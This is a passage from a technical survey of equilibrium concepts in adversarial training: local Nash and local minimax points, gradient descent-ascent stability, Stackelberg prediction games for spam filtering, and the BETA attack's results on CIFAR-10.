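Here γ is the loss's minimum curvature as a function of the prediction, and M is its maximum slope. ε limits how far the data distribution shifts when predictions change, and C can be any number such that no example becomes more than C times rarer. If this factor is below 1 and the available functions form a convex set, retraining converges to a single set of predictions, though more than one set of weights may produce them.

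For networks of a fixed size, the guarantee is weaker and applies to squared error. The factor doubles, and retraining is guaranteed only to bring the predictions close to those of the model that would be stable if the learner could use any function. The remaining distance is proportional to the networks' approximation error, and within it the predictions may keep changing with each retraining.

The paper's main example is a lender whose rejected applicants return with new, randomly drawn features. If r is the lowest rejection probability any applicant faces, the factor for networks is 2(1 − r)/r. This is below 1 only when r exceeds ⅔, so even the most creditworthy applicant must have more than a two-in-three chance of rejection. At such rates, most redrawing happens whatever the model predicts, so the data depend only weakly on the model. In an experiment on credit data with a small two-layer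 network, retraining converged at r = 0.7 and r = 0.9, as expected from the theory.

A deliberate attacker can violate the conditions. Mofakhami and colleagues measure shifts in the data by the χ² divergence, which is infinite if the new data include examples that previously had zero probability. A spammer who adds a word that never appeared in earlier mail causes such a shift. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data move, would allow such changes, but retraining might then never converge. In the paper's counterexample, the model is a multiple m of a fixed function, and each retraining replaces m with 3.75/m. Starting from 1.5, m alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever, however small the bound on how much the data shift in response to the model. Retraining reaches the stable value, about 1.94, only if it starts there.

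## Local Nash equilibria and local minimax points

Every equilibrium so far compares a player's action with all of that player's alternatives. Gradient training can't make that comparison, because a gradient describes the loss only near the current weights and attack. Local equilibria rule out only improvements from small changes. Their definitions differ mainly in whether the attacker may respond when the learner makes a small change.

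### Local Nash equilibrium

A pair (θ\*, δ\*) is a local Nash equilibrium if there is some radius r > 0 such that

f(θ\*, δ) ≤ f(θ\*, δ\*) ≤ f(θ, δ\*)

for every θ within r of θ\* and every δ within r of δ\*. This is the ordinary definition restricted to small deviations, so every Nash equilibrium is also a local one.

If f is smooth and neither action lies on the edge of its set, one can check for a local Nash equilibrium using derivatives at a single point. To first order, both gradients, ∇_θ f and ∇_δ f, must be zero, which makes the pair a stationary point. The second-order conditions use two matrices of second derivatives, A for the curvature of f in θ and B for its curvature in δ. At a local Nash equilibrium, A is positive semi-definite and B is negative semi-definite. Conversely, any stationary point where A is positive definite and B is negative definite is a local Nash equilibrium,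 which Jin and colleagues call strict. The matrix of mixed derivatives, C, measures how one player's move changes the other player's slope. It does not appear in these conditions because each player takes the other's action as fixed.

At a Nash equilibrium on the boundary of an action set, the gradients need not be zero. In the one-unit network game, the weights (2, 2) and the attack that lowers x by 0.3 form a Nash equilibrium although neither gradient is zero. Each player would gain by moving further in its current direction, but has reached the limit of its action set.

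A local Nash equilibrium may not exist. Jin and colleagues give the example f = sin(θ + δ), where each player may choose any number. Both first derivatives equal cos(θ + δ), so at a stationary point the sine is either 1 or −1. The learner can lower the loss by moving in either direction if the sine is 1, and the attacker can raise it by moving in either direction if the sine is −1. The game therefore has no local Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and so no global one.

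### Letting the attacker respond

Jin and colleagues argue that the local Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for adversarial training, because there the learner moves first. They start instead from the global minimax point, the Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game, which satisfies

f(θ\*, δ) ≤ f(θ\*, δ\*) ≤ max over δ′ of f(θ, δ′)

for every θ and δ. Only the right inequality differs from the Nash condition.

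To make this local, they limit how far the attacker may move in reply. A pair is a local minimax point if there are a radius r₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(r) → 0 as r → 0, such that

f(θ\*, δ) ≤ f(θ\*, δ\*) ≤ max over δ′ within h(r) of δ\* of f(θ, δ′)

for every r up to r₀, every θ within r of θ\* and every δ within r of δ\*.

The function h bounds how far the attacker may adjust after the learner has moved by up to r. If h(r) = 0, the attacker can't adjust and the condition becomes that of a local Nash equilibrium, so every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point. If h(r) didn't have to shrink with r, the attacker could jump to a distant attack, and whether a pair was a local minimax point would depend on the loss far from that pair. Requiring h(r) → 0 as r → 0 prevents this without fixing how fast h(r) must shrink, since the attacker may have to move much further than the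 learner did.

In the sine game, any pair with θ + δ = π/2 is a local minimax point with h(r) = r. When the learner moves, the attacker moves by the same amount in the opposite direction and restores the loss to 1.

For continuous f, local minimax points can also be described without h. Let g_ε(θ) be the highest loss the attacker can reach against θ when it searches only within a distance ε of δ\*. The pair (θ\*, δ\*) is a local minimax point exactly when δ\* is a local maximum of the loss against θ\* and θ\* is a local minimum of g_ε for every sufficiently small ε.

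### The curvature condition

Near a stationary point, if the learner moves by a and the attacker by b, the loss changes by approximately

½ aᵀAa + aᵀCb + ½ bᵀBb.

Suppose B is negative definite, so that the attacker is at a strict local maximum. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the attacker's best small reply, b = −B⁻¹Cᵀa. Substituting it leaves

½ aᵀ(A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ)a.

The matrix in brackets is the Schur complement, which is the curvature of the learner's loss once the attacker has adjusted. When B is negative definite, the Schur complement must be positive semi-definite at any local minimax point, and any stationary point where it is positive definite is a strict local minimax point.

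Because B is negative definite, the term −CB⁻¹Cᵀ can only add curvature. The attacker's reply can therefore turn a direction in which the learner would gain into one in which it loses. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with

f = −θ² + 5θδ − δ²

at the point (0, 0). Here A = −2, B = −2 and C = 5. Since A is negative, (0, 0) isn't a local Nash equilibrium. If the attacker stays at 0, the learner can move to θ = 0.1 and lower the loss from 0 to −0.01. But the Schur complement is −2 + 25/2 = 10.5, so (0, 0) is a strict local minimax point. The attacker's best reply to θ = 0.1 is δ = 0.25, which raises the loss to 0.0525.

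The attacker doesn't need its best reply to deter the learner. Copying the learner's move (δ = θ) takes less than half as much adjustment as the best reply and already gives a loss of 3θ². A reply of about 0.21θ is just enough to cancel the learner's gain.

### Where local and global solutions disagree

A global minimum of a function is always a local minimum, but a global minimax point need not be a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues show this with f = 0.2θδ − cos δ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and δ between −2π and 2π.

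At θ = 0 the attacker has two equally good replies, π and −π, both with a loss of 1. The reply near π becomes better if θ rises, and the one near −π becomes better if θ falls. The robust loss is therefore about 1 + 0.63|θ|, which has a sharp minimum at θ = 0, so the global minimax points are (0, π) and (0, −π). Neither point is stationary. At (0, π), for example, the loss has slope 0.2π ≈ 0.63 in θ, so a learner facing an attacker that stays near π would lower θ.

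A learner who follows that slope lowers θ until it reaches −1, while the attacker settles at about 2.94. The pair (−1, 2.94) is a local Nash equilibrium with a loss of 0.39, yet an attacker who jumps to about −3.34 raises the loss to 1.65. This pair and its mirror image, (1, −2.94), are the game's only local Nash equilibria and its only local minimax points. Their values of θ, −1 and 1, have the highest robust loss of any θ the learner could commit to.

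Local minimax points may also fail to exist. The guessing game, with loss (θ − δ)² on the interval from 0 to 1, has none. The attacker is at a local maximum only at an endpoint, say 1. The learner can then lower the loss by moving slightly towards 1, and no nearby reply by the attacker can bring it back up. At θ = 0.6, the loss is 0.16 if the attacker stays at 1. The attacker could raise it to 0.36 by jumping to 0, but that reply is not nearby. Jin and colleagues' own example, δ² − 2θδ on the interval from −1 to 1, equals (θ − δ)² − θ². It has no local minimax point for the same reason, and nor does the spam filter with two hidden units.

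| Game | Local Nash equilibria | Local minimax points | Global minimax points |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(θ + δ) | None | All pairs where the sine is 1 | All pairs where the sine is 1 |
| −θ² + 5θδ − δ² | None | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0.2θδ − cos δ | (−1, 2.94) and (1, −2.94) | (−1, 2.94) and (1, −2.94) | (0, π) and (0, −π) |
| (θ − δ)² | None | None | (½, 0) and (½, 1) |

The problem in the last two games arises because the attacker has two separate good replies. Jin and colleagues prove that a global minimax point is also a local one if, for every θ, all the attacker's local maxima are equally good and the loss is strongly concave around each of them. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) reports that local and global minimax points are in a sense equivalent in quadratic games, even those that aren't convex-concave.

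Yuri Evtushenko's 1974 definition keeps more of the global solutions but isn't truly local, because a pair qualifies if it is a global minimax point within some neighbourhood, however large. In the cosine game, (0, −π) qualifies, but it stops qualifying if the attacker's range shrinks to [−2π, 0], although nothing near (0, −π) has changed.

### What gradient descent-ascent settles on

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) moves both players at once:

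θ ← θ − (η/γ) ∇_θ f(θ, δ)

δ ← δ + η ∇_δ f(θ, δ)

Here η is the attacker's step size, and γ is how many times faster the attacker moves than the learner. When η is small, GDA behaves much like taking γ attack steps for every learner step. Adversarial training with 40 PGD steps per weight update therefore resembles GDA with a large γ, except that PGD usually restarts from a random perturbation instead of continuing from the last attack.

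A stationary point is stable if GDA returns to it after any small displacement. For small steps, this happens if every eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (−A/γ, −C/γ) and (Cᵀ, B) has a negative real part.

In the game −θ² + 5θδ − δ², the matrix at (0, 0) has rows (2/γ, −5/γ) and (5, −2). Its eigenvalues sum to 2/γ − 2 and have product 21/γ. Because the product is positive, their real parts have the same sign as the sum, so the point is stable exactly when γ > 1. At equal speeds (γ = 1), the players spiral outward. If the attacker is twice as fast (γ = 2) and η is below about 0.095, they spiral in to (0, 0).

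GDA can also converge to a point where the attacker is at a local minimum of the loss it is trying to maximize. This can happen at (0, 0) in the game θ² + 2θδ + ½δ², which Jin and colleagues use for the case of equal speeds. The eigenvalues there have the sum 1 − 2/γ and the product 2/γ, so GDA is stable whenever γ < 2. Each time the attacker moves away, the learner responds quickly enough to pull the loss below zero, and the attacker comes back, so the learner is in effect moving second. If the attacker is more than twice as fast as the learner, it escapes.

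The general results follow the same pattern.

| Stationary point | Equal speeds | Much faster attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Strict local Nash equilibrium | Stable | Stable |
| Strict local minimax point that isn't a local Nash equilibrium | Stable or not | Stable |
| B is singular (the attacker's curvature is zero in some direction) | Stable or not | Stable or not |
| Any other | Stable or not | Not stable |

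Jin and colleagues proved the results in the last column in the limit where γ grows without bound. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, showed that a finite ratio is enough. Each sufficiently regular stationary point has a threshold ratio above which it is stable if it is a strict local minimax point and unstable if it isn't. In one of their examples, a strict local minimax point has a threshold of 2. They give a way to compute the threshold, but it requires the curvature at the point itself, so it can't be used to choose a ratio before training.

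Both results describe what happens near a stationary point, but neither guarantees that GDA gets close to one. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (2026) notes that GDA may cycle or diverge. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves that even finding a stationary point is intractable in the worst case.

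Some of the exceptions with a singular B are valid equilibria. In the game θδ, (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium, but the attacker's curvature is zero and simultaneous steps spiral outward at every speed ratio. The extragradient method fixes this by taking a trial step and then moving from the original point using the gradient at the trial point. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) proves that, with a faster attacker, this method converges under mild conditions to points that satisfy the second-order necessary condition, without assuming that B is nonsingular.

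A point can satisfy a necessary condition without being a local minimax point. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a method that combines gradient steps with direct comparisons of loss values. The comparisons detect when the attacker could still do better nearby, which derivatives can miss. The guarantee covers points where the full matrix of second derivatives is nonsingular and h satisfies an extra condition, described below. These points include the pair (0, 0) in the game θδ.

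### Neural networks rarely meet the strict conditions

Fiez and Ratliff point out that in almost all smooth zero-sum games, every local equilibrium is strict. Games with ReLU networks are exceptions because of the networks' rescaling symmetry. Without weight decay, both A and the Schur complement have zero curvature in the rescaling direction, so neither strict condition can hold.

With ReLU units and the logistic loss, the loss is convex in the attack δ within each linear region, so B is never negative definite there. Unless the loss is locally flat, the attacker's local maxima lie on the edge of the allowed set or on the kinks between regions. The definition of a local minimax point still applies to such attacks, but the Schur complement does not. The theorems about GDA therefore fit smooth networks with attacks in the interior of the allowed set much better than they fit the usual case.

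### Close relatives

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) independently arrived at nearly the same idea in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*. In their differential Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker's reply is a smooth function of θ, found by setting the attacker's gradient to zero. With the attacker replying this way, the learner's loss as a function of θ must have zero gradient and a positive definite Hessian. In a smooth zero-sum game where B is negative definite, this is equivalent to a strict local minimax point. Unlike the local minimax point, the definition also covers attackers whose objective is not the negative of the learner's.

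They also changed the learner's update so that it accounts for how the attacker's reply changes, not just the slope at the current attack. In zero-sum games, the only stable points of this method are Stackelberg equilibria. When they trained GANs with ordinary simultaneous steps, the networks sometimes settled at points that were Stackelberg but not Nash equilibria, and both networks performed well there.

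The calm local minimax point of Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems*, limits how much further than the learner the attacker may move. It requires h(r) ≤ κr for some constant κ. Every strict local minimax point qualifies. Their example of one that doesn't is

f = −θ² + 2θδ³ − δ⁶ = −(θ − δ³)²

at (0, 0). To bring the loss back to zero the attacker needs δ to equal the cube root of θ. If the learner moves by 0.001, the attacker must move by 0.1, a hundred times as far. If the learner moves by 0.000001, the ratio is ten thousand, so no κ is large enough.

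The extra requirement lets Ma and colleagues derive optimality conditions for losses with kinks and for actions on the edge of their sets. In one of their examples, a classifier with a single parameter θ is trained against an adversary who weights two categories of data. The losses on the categories are −θ³ + θ and −θ³, and the adversary gives the first a weight δ between 0 and 1, so f = δθ − θ³. At (0, 0) the learner would gain by raising θ if the weights stayed fixed, so this isn't a local Nash equilibrium. But raising θ makes the first category's loss the larger one, and shifting a little weight onto it cancels the gain. So (0, 0) is a calm local minimax point even though B = 0.

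*Convergence Analysis of Randomized SGDA under NC-PŁ Condition* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same game, with f = θδ + θ³ and δ between −2 and 2, to distinguish two kinds of stationary point. At a Nash-type point, both gradients of f are zero. At a Stackelberg-type point, the robust loss φ has zero gradient and the attacker plays a best reply. The pair (0, 0) is only of the first kind. Although φ(θ) = 2|θ| + θ³ has a local minimum at 0, it also has a kink there and so has no gradient.

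A different relaxation comes from Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*. Their proximal equilibrium lets the attacker move as far as it likes but penalizes it for the distance. In the notation used here, (θ\*, δ\*) is a λ-proximal equilibrium if, for every θ and δ,

f(θ\*, δ) ≤ f(θ\*, δ\*) ≤ max over δ′ of [ f(θ, δ′) − (λ/2)‖δ′ − δ\*‖² ].

With λ = 0 this is a global minimax point, and as λ goes to infinity it becomes a Nash equilibrium. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes the values in between as a spectrum. A pair that qualifies for one λ also qualifies for every smaller λ. Unlike the other definitions in this section, this one is global because it compares θ\* with every θ.

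In the game −θ² + 5θδ − δ², the right-hand side at (0, 0) is θ² · (25/(4 + 2λ) − 1), so the pair is a proximal equilibrium for every λ up to 10.5. This bound equals the Schur complement only because A and B are equal here. The guessing game has proximal equilibria only at λ = 0. With any positive λ, the learner can move slightly away from ½, and the penalty for jumping to the other endpoint exceeds the attacker's gain.

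Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether trained GANs reach a Nash equilibrium. They trained three standard types on two image collections for 200,000 steps, then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. At a local Nash equilibrium, this extra training should not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six cases the loss fell quickly, and the generated images became much worse. When they repeated the test with the proximal objective at λ = 0.1, which let the discriminator respond a little, the loss and the images barely changed. This is good evidence that training can stop at points that are equilibria only if the second player can respond, although the experiments used GANs and not classifiers under attack.

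### When the attacker can't see the model

The sequential notions are easy to justify when attackers can study the filter before they act. In a zero-sum game, they are also justified when attackers cannot. A learner who commits to θ\* never loses more than φ(θ\*), whether or not the attacker has seen the model, and hiding the model can only help. A local Nash equilibrium does not give this guarantee. In the cosine game, the loss at equilibrium is 0.39, but a better attack raises it to 1.65.

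The argument for the simultaneous notions is that some attackers can't see the model, such as a spammer who loses the account after one bad guess. Such an attacker can't respond to a small change in the weights. In the game −θ² + 5θδ − δ², only the attacker's response keeps the learner at (0, 0), so without it the learner does better by moving. A learner who plans for a fully informed attacker may also accept more error than necessary, as in the triangle example, where keeping a random draw secret lowered the robust error.

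But that gain comes from randomizing, so a local Nash equilibrium in pure strategies doesn't capture it. The natural concept for an attacker who can't see the model is the mixed equilibrium, where the order of moves doesn't matter.

Jin and colleagues show that one can approximate a mixed equilibrium by solving sequential games. The learner picks N models at once, and the attacker responds to their average loss. The learner's best choice comes within ε of the mixed equilibrium's value if N is of order d · (LD/ε)² · log(LD/ε), where d is the number of values the attacker controls, L is how fast the loss can change, and D is the size of the action sets. With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and LD/ε = 10, N is about 180,000, times an unspecified constant. A method for solving sequential games would therefore be enough in principle, but training that many networks is impractical.

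Which player moves second also depends partly on speed. A mail provider that retrains every day is faster than a spam campaign that reuses its templates for weeks, even if the spammer could eventually work out the filter. The provider's situation is closer to that of the learner in the game θ² + 2θδ + ½δ², who answers every move before the attacker gains from it. In GDA the designer sets γ, and the usual choice of a fast attacker assumes that real attackers adapt faster than the model does. That seems right for published software but is less obvious for a filter on a server, although a kit like TheMailer narrows the difference between the two cases.

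Confining the attacker to small adjustments is hard to justify in either setting. A spammer can replace the whole message, and nothing keeps the next attack close to the last one. Gradient training, however, does confine the learner to small steps. Liu and colleagues use a definition that reflects this asymmetry, in which θ\* is a local minimum of the robust loss φ and δ\* is a best reply among all the allowed attacks. Such a pair always exists on compact sets, because every global minimax point is one. The definition selects θ = 0 in the cosine game and θ = ½ in the guessing game, and φ(θ\*) is an upper limit on the damage from any allowed attack. However, checking that a pair meets the definition requires solving the inner maximization exactly.

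## Attackers whose goal is not the exact opposite of the learner's

A learner that minimizes the robust loss φ prepares even for attacks that nobody would want to carry out, which can make its filter worse against real attackers. If the attacker has its own goals, the learner can plan for fewer replies, but it then has to know which reply the attacker will choose when two suit the attacker equally well.

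### What attackers gain and lose

An attacker whose goal was the exact opposite of a spam filter's would also tamper with legitimate mail to get it blocked, since blocked invoices hurt the email provider. Spammers care only about their own messages, and a malware author gains nothing when a scanner deletes someone else's harmless program. Some "attackers" have no interest in the model at all, such as Brückner's example of viruses that become resistant to the drugs a prediction model recommends. He also mentions credit card fraudsters, who adjust the amounts they charge to avoid triggering alerts. If they charge less as a result, a detector can reduce fraud without raising an alarm.

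Attackers also lose something when they change their data. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a filter that classifies emails using vectors produced by BERT, a language model. A phishing email warned that the recipient's account had been compromised. Rewording the warning with near-synonyms got it past the filter, and the new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to the old one, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A string of meaningless letters scored even better on the attacker's loss function, but nobody would click on it. Its similarity was only 0.735, so the paper limits the attacker to messages whose similarity to the original is above a threshold such as 0.9.

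### The Stackelberg prediction game

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modelled an attacker who has its own costs and sees the filter before acting. The two cost functions have the same form as in the convex prediction game. For each filter θ, let R(θ) be the set of changed data x̃ that minimize the attacker's cost. The learner then solves

min over θ of max over x̃ in R(θ) of learner's cost(θ, x̃).

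Here the maximum runs only over the actions the attacker would choose, rather than over every possible action as in a worst-case game.

The attacker's reply is easy to calculate for a linear filter if the attacker's loss is simply the score, all emails have equal weight, and the penalty is the average of ½σ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖². The attacker then moves every email to x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − θ/σ, which lowers its score by ‖θ‖²/σ. If θ has length 2 and σ = 8, every score falls by 0.5. The hinge loss is zero when spam scores at least 1 and legitimate mail scores at most −1. To reach zero loss after the attack, the learner therefore needs the original emails to score at least 1.5 for spam and at most −0.5 for legitimate mail. Larger weights lead to larger edits, and the learner takes this into account when it chooses θ.

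The main theorem depends on the attacker having a single best reply. It assumes that the attacker's loss is convex in the score, that the penalty is the squared distance, and that some email exists for every point in feature space. As in the convex prediction game, the attacker's objective then has exactly one minimum. Several emails may have the features at that minimum, but the filter gives them all the same score, so the learner's loss is the same whichever one arrives and the inner maximum is unnecessary. Like the theorem for simultaneous moves, this one excludes exactly opposed losses unless they are linear.

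In the spam experiments, a version that gives the attacker its own logistic loss did significantly better than the worst-case version in 48 of 80 comparisons on later mail, and significantly worse in 9. Against the simultaneous-move version, the result was almost even, 16 to 14. On these emails, then, getting the attacker's goal right mattered much more than getting the order of moves right. With σ = 4, the simulated senders added or deleted about 32 words per spam email but only 3 per legitimate email, although both kinds of sender had the same loss function in the model. Legitimate emails mostly had low scores already, so their senders had little to gain from editing.

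### Optimistic and pessimistic equilibria

When the attacker has several best replies, the learner must assume which one the attacker will choose. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes the two main assumptions for a defender and an attacker, which give the optimistic and pessimistic solutions.

- In an optimistic Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker breaks ties in the learner's favour, so the learner minimizes its lowest cost over R(θ).
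- In a pessimistic one, the attacker breaks ties against the learner, so the learner minimizes its highest cost over R(θ).

The distinction between the optimistic and pessimistic versions does not arise in zero-sum games, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the learner. According to *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025), the optimistic version is more common in bilevel optimization, the study of problems in which one player's optimum is a constraint on the other's. Brückner and Scheffer use the pessimistic version. Brückner defines the equilibrium optimistically in his general chapter on games and pessimistically in the chapter on prediction games. The two definitions are equivalent in the latter chapter because the attacker's reply is unique.

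They can differ in a very small game. The learner chooses a strictness w between 0 and 1, and its loss is w, plus 1 if the attacker attacks. The attacker gains 0.5 − w by attacking and 0 by abstaining.

| Strictness w | Attacker's reply | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attacks | 1 |
| 0.49 | Attacks | 1.49 |
| 0.5, tie broken in the learner's favour | Abstains | 0.5 |
| 0.5, tie broken against the learner | Attacks | 1.5 |
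| 0.51 | Abstains | 0.51 |
| 1 | Abstains | 1 |

The optimistic solution is w = 0.5, with a cost of 0.5. The pessimistic problem has no solution, because the learner can bring its cost arbitrarily close to the infimum of 0.5 by choosing w slightly above 0.5, but at w = 0.5 the cost jumps to 1.5.

This matters little in practice, because the learner can choose 0.51 and lose almost nothing. The optimistic solution is dangerous to use, because if the learner has underestimated the attacker's gain by even 0.001, the attacker strictly prefers to attack at w = 0.5 and the learner's loss triples. A learner whose estimate of the gain could be off by up to 0.05 should choose a strictness a little above 0.55.

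The same game shows that a worst-case model can miss the benefit of deterring an attacker. If the attacker always attacks, being strict doesn't help the learner, so it would choose w = 0 and have a loss of 1. If both players move at once, the only Nash equilibrium is also w = 0 with an attack. But if the learner commits first to w = 0.51, it deters the attacker and nearly halves its loss. Moving first never gives the learner this advantage in a zero-sum game.

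With continuous costs and compact action sets, the optimistic problem has a solution, because a limit of best replies is a best reply. The pessimistic problem may not have one. If every θ has exactly one best reply, then that reply changes continuously with θ, and both problems have solutions, which are the same.

*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) keeps the pessimistic rule but drops the assumptions that guarantee a single reply. The attacker tunes a probability distribution and draws messages from it. The paper proves that the attacker's best settings aren't unique, but the two settings in the proof generate the same message. This tie makes no difference to the learner, because ties matter only when the tied replies give the learner different losses.

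On spam received up to 2007, the new model beat the 2011 model in every test year from 2003 on, for at least one setting of how much data the attacker generates. On fake Amazon reviews, it did worse from 2004 to 2006 and matched or beat the older model after that, again for at least one setting. Choosing the best setting for each year with hindsight favors the new model, and its results also depended heavily on where the algorithm started. The algorithm solves equations that a pessimistic solution satisfies under certain conditions, but it doesn't check that the attacker's reply is the best one available. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the new attacker model than about how ties should be broken.

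### Why networks make ties and jumps common

In the spam filter with two hidden units, messages at 0 and 4 are both best replies for the attacker when θ = 2. If θ rises slightly, the only best reply is 0, and if θ falls slightly, it is 4. In the zero-sum version, this jump creates a kink in the robust loss but no discontinuity, because the two replies do equal harm to the learner at θ = 2.

Now suppose that a message at 4 carries malware and does the learner ten times as much harm as an advertisement at 0, while the spammer earns the same from either. The learner's loss jumps tenfold as θ falls past 2. The learner wants θ as close to 2 as possible while staying above it, so the pessimistic problem again has no solution.

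Under the assumptions of the 2011 theorem, a linear filter with a squared penalty on the attacker avoids jumps in the attacker's best reply, because the attacker's loss has only one local minimum. A network's score can rise and fall many times across the attacker's options, so several very different edits may each be locally optimal. Training changes the values of these edits at different rates, and the attacker's reply jumps whenever one edit overtakes another as the best overall. In a network with many weights, the points where two edits tie for best typically form surfaces in weight space, which a training run can easily cross.

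Some ties between attacks also remain when the weights change slightly. If a spammer cares only whether a message arrives, all edits that get it through with some margin are equally good to the spammer, and they stay equally good after a small update. But the learner trains on a smooth loss, which differs from one edit to another.

### Why higher cross-entropy need not mean more errors

In adversarial training, both players use the same loss, which seems to avoid these problems. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the players should not share a loss. Both players' ultimate objective is the classification error, which is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 otherwise. This function is flat almost everywhere, so gradient methods cannot optimize it, and the learner minimizes cross-entropy as a surrogate.

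The substitution makes sense for the learner. When a network gets a label wrong, it gives the true label a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is therefore an upper bound on the classification error, and a learner who brings it close to zero also brings the error close to zero. The bound does not help the attacker, because raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself.

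The worked example is a linear classifier with three classes, whose scores for an input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), its true class is the first, and the attacker can move it by a distance of up to 0.8.

| Attack | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | 0.55 | Correct |
| (0, 0.8), which maximizes cross-entropy | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | Correct |
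| (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | Wrong |

The first attack has a higher cross-entropy because it brings the scores of both wrong classes closer to that of the true class. An error requires only one wrong class to score higher than the true class, which the second attack achieves.

The two goals can diverge only so far. With K classes, a correct prediction gives the true label a probability of at least 1/K, so the cross-entropy is at most log K. For ten classes, a loss above 2.30 therefore guarantees an error, a loss below 0.69 rules one out, and a loss in between is compatible with either. The number of classes must grow without limit for the loss to be arbitrarily large without an error, as Robey and colleagues say it can be.

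With two classes the thresholds coincide, so an attacker who fully maximizes cross-entropy finds an error whenever one exists, apart from exact ties. The mismatch therefore doesn't affect a spam filter or malware detector that has only two labels, though approximate attacks can still fail for other reasons.

### The BETA attack

Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy for the learner and give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, they define the negative margin as the score of class j minus the score of the true class. A positive value means that the network makes an error. Their attack, called BETA (Best Targeted Attack), works as follows:

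1. For each wrong class, take gradient steps on the input that raise its negative margin, projecting back into the allowed set after each step.
2. Compare the results and keep the change with the largest negative margin.

In the training version, BETA-AT, the learner then updates the network to lower its cross-entropy on the changed input.

If the attacker finds the true maximum and it is negative, no allowed change can cause an error. But gradient steps can miss the maximum, as they can in PGD, so a negative result from them does not rule out an error.

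The paper calls maximizing the margin equivalent to maximizing the classification error, which is slightly too strong. Any change that maximizes the margin is a best reply for an attacker who wants errors, but when no attack can succeed, every other allowed change is a best reply too. In that case, BETA selects the change that comes closest to causing an error. A pessimistic learner would instead prepare for the one with the highest cross-entropy, which is what ordinary adversarial training looks for. Maximizing the margin is therefore a reasonable way to break ties, but it doesn't follow from the attacker's interest in errors alone.

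The learner's half of the argument also has a gap, because an upper bound on the error is informative only when it is small. In the experiments by Robey and colleagues, the networks misclassify about half of the test images under attack. When the bound is this large, lowering the loss does not necessarily lower the error. Robey and colleagues cite two papers that claimed no convex surrogate is reliable under attack, even for linear models, and a third that disputes this.

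### Results on CIFAR-10

The training experiments used ResNet-18 networks and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly, both at its best checkpoint (chosen on held-out data) and at the end of training. APGD is a variant of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Training attack | Checkpoint | No attack | PGD, 40 steps | APGD |
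|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | Best | 83.7 | 45.9 | 44.4 |
| PGD, 10 steps | Last | 83.2 | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| BETA, 10 steps | Best | 85.4 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| BETA, 10 steps | Last | 85.3 | 45.0 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | Best | 82.1 | 49.2 | 45.3 |
| BETA, 20 steps | Last | 81.7 | 48.7 | 45.3 |

With ten attack steps, the best checkpoints are about equally robust. BETA's advantage appears at the end of training, when the PGD-trained network has lost more than six points against 40-step PGD and the BETA-trained network has lost almost nothing. This late decline is called robust overfitting. If weak attacks were seriously harming ordinary adversarial training, one would expect a clear gap at the best checkpoint too. With 20 steps, BETA is ahead, but by less than one point under APGD, and the comparison doesn't include PGD training with 20 steps.

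BETA also needs much more computation, because it attacks each of the nine wrong classes separately. The experiments don't establish whether the new objective or the additional search prevents the decline. Two other methods, ReBAT and RPAT++, also prevent it. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), they end training within 0.3 points of their best checkpoints, at about 51% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. The network and the test differ from those used for BETA, so the accuracies aren't directly comparable.

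When used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models and ran about five times as fast. However, APGD-T, the targeted attack within AutoAttack, did equally well or slightly better on all nine with the same number of steps. Aiming at one wrong class at a time was an established way to find errors before BETA, and Robey and colleagues acknowledge that Gowal and colleagues had already found it more accurate for estimating robustness.

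No independent replication of the training results seems to have been published. A later thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), restates the argument and the comparison with AutoAttack. Common practice hasn't changed much. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) writes adversarial training as a bilevel problem, as Robey and colleagues did, but gives both players the same cross-entropy loss, which makes the game zero-sum again.

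## How hard local equilibria are to find, and weaker concepts that are easier

An exact local Nash equilibrium may not exist, as in the guessing game. Approximate ones always exist when the loss is smooth and the action sets are compact and convex, but results from 2026 indicate that no algorithm can find them efficiently in every zero-sum game. Efficient methods exist for games with more structure and for weaker equilibrium concepts, but some of these weaker concepts give the learner very little information about what an attacker could do.

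### Approximate local equilibria

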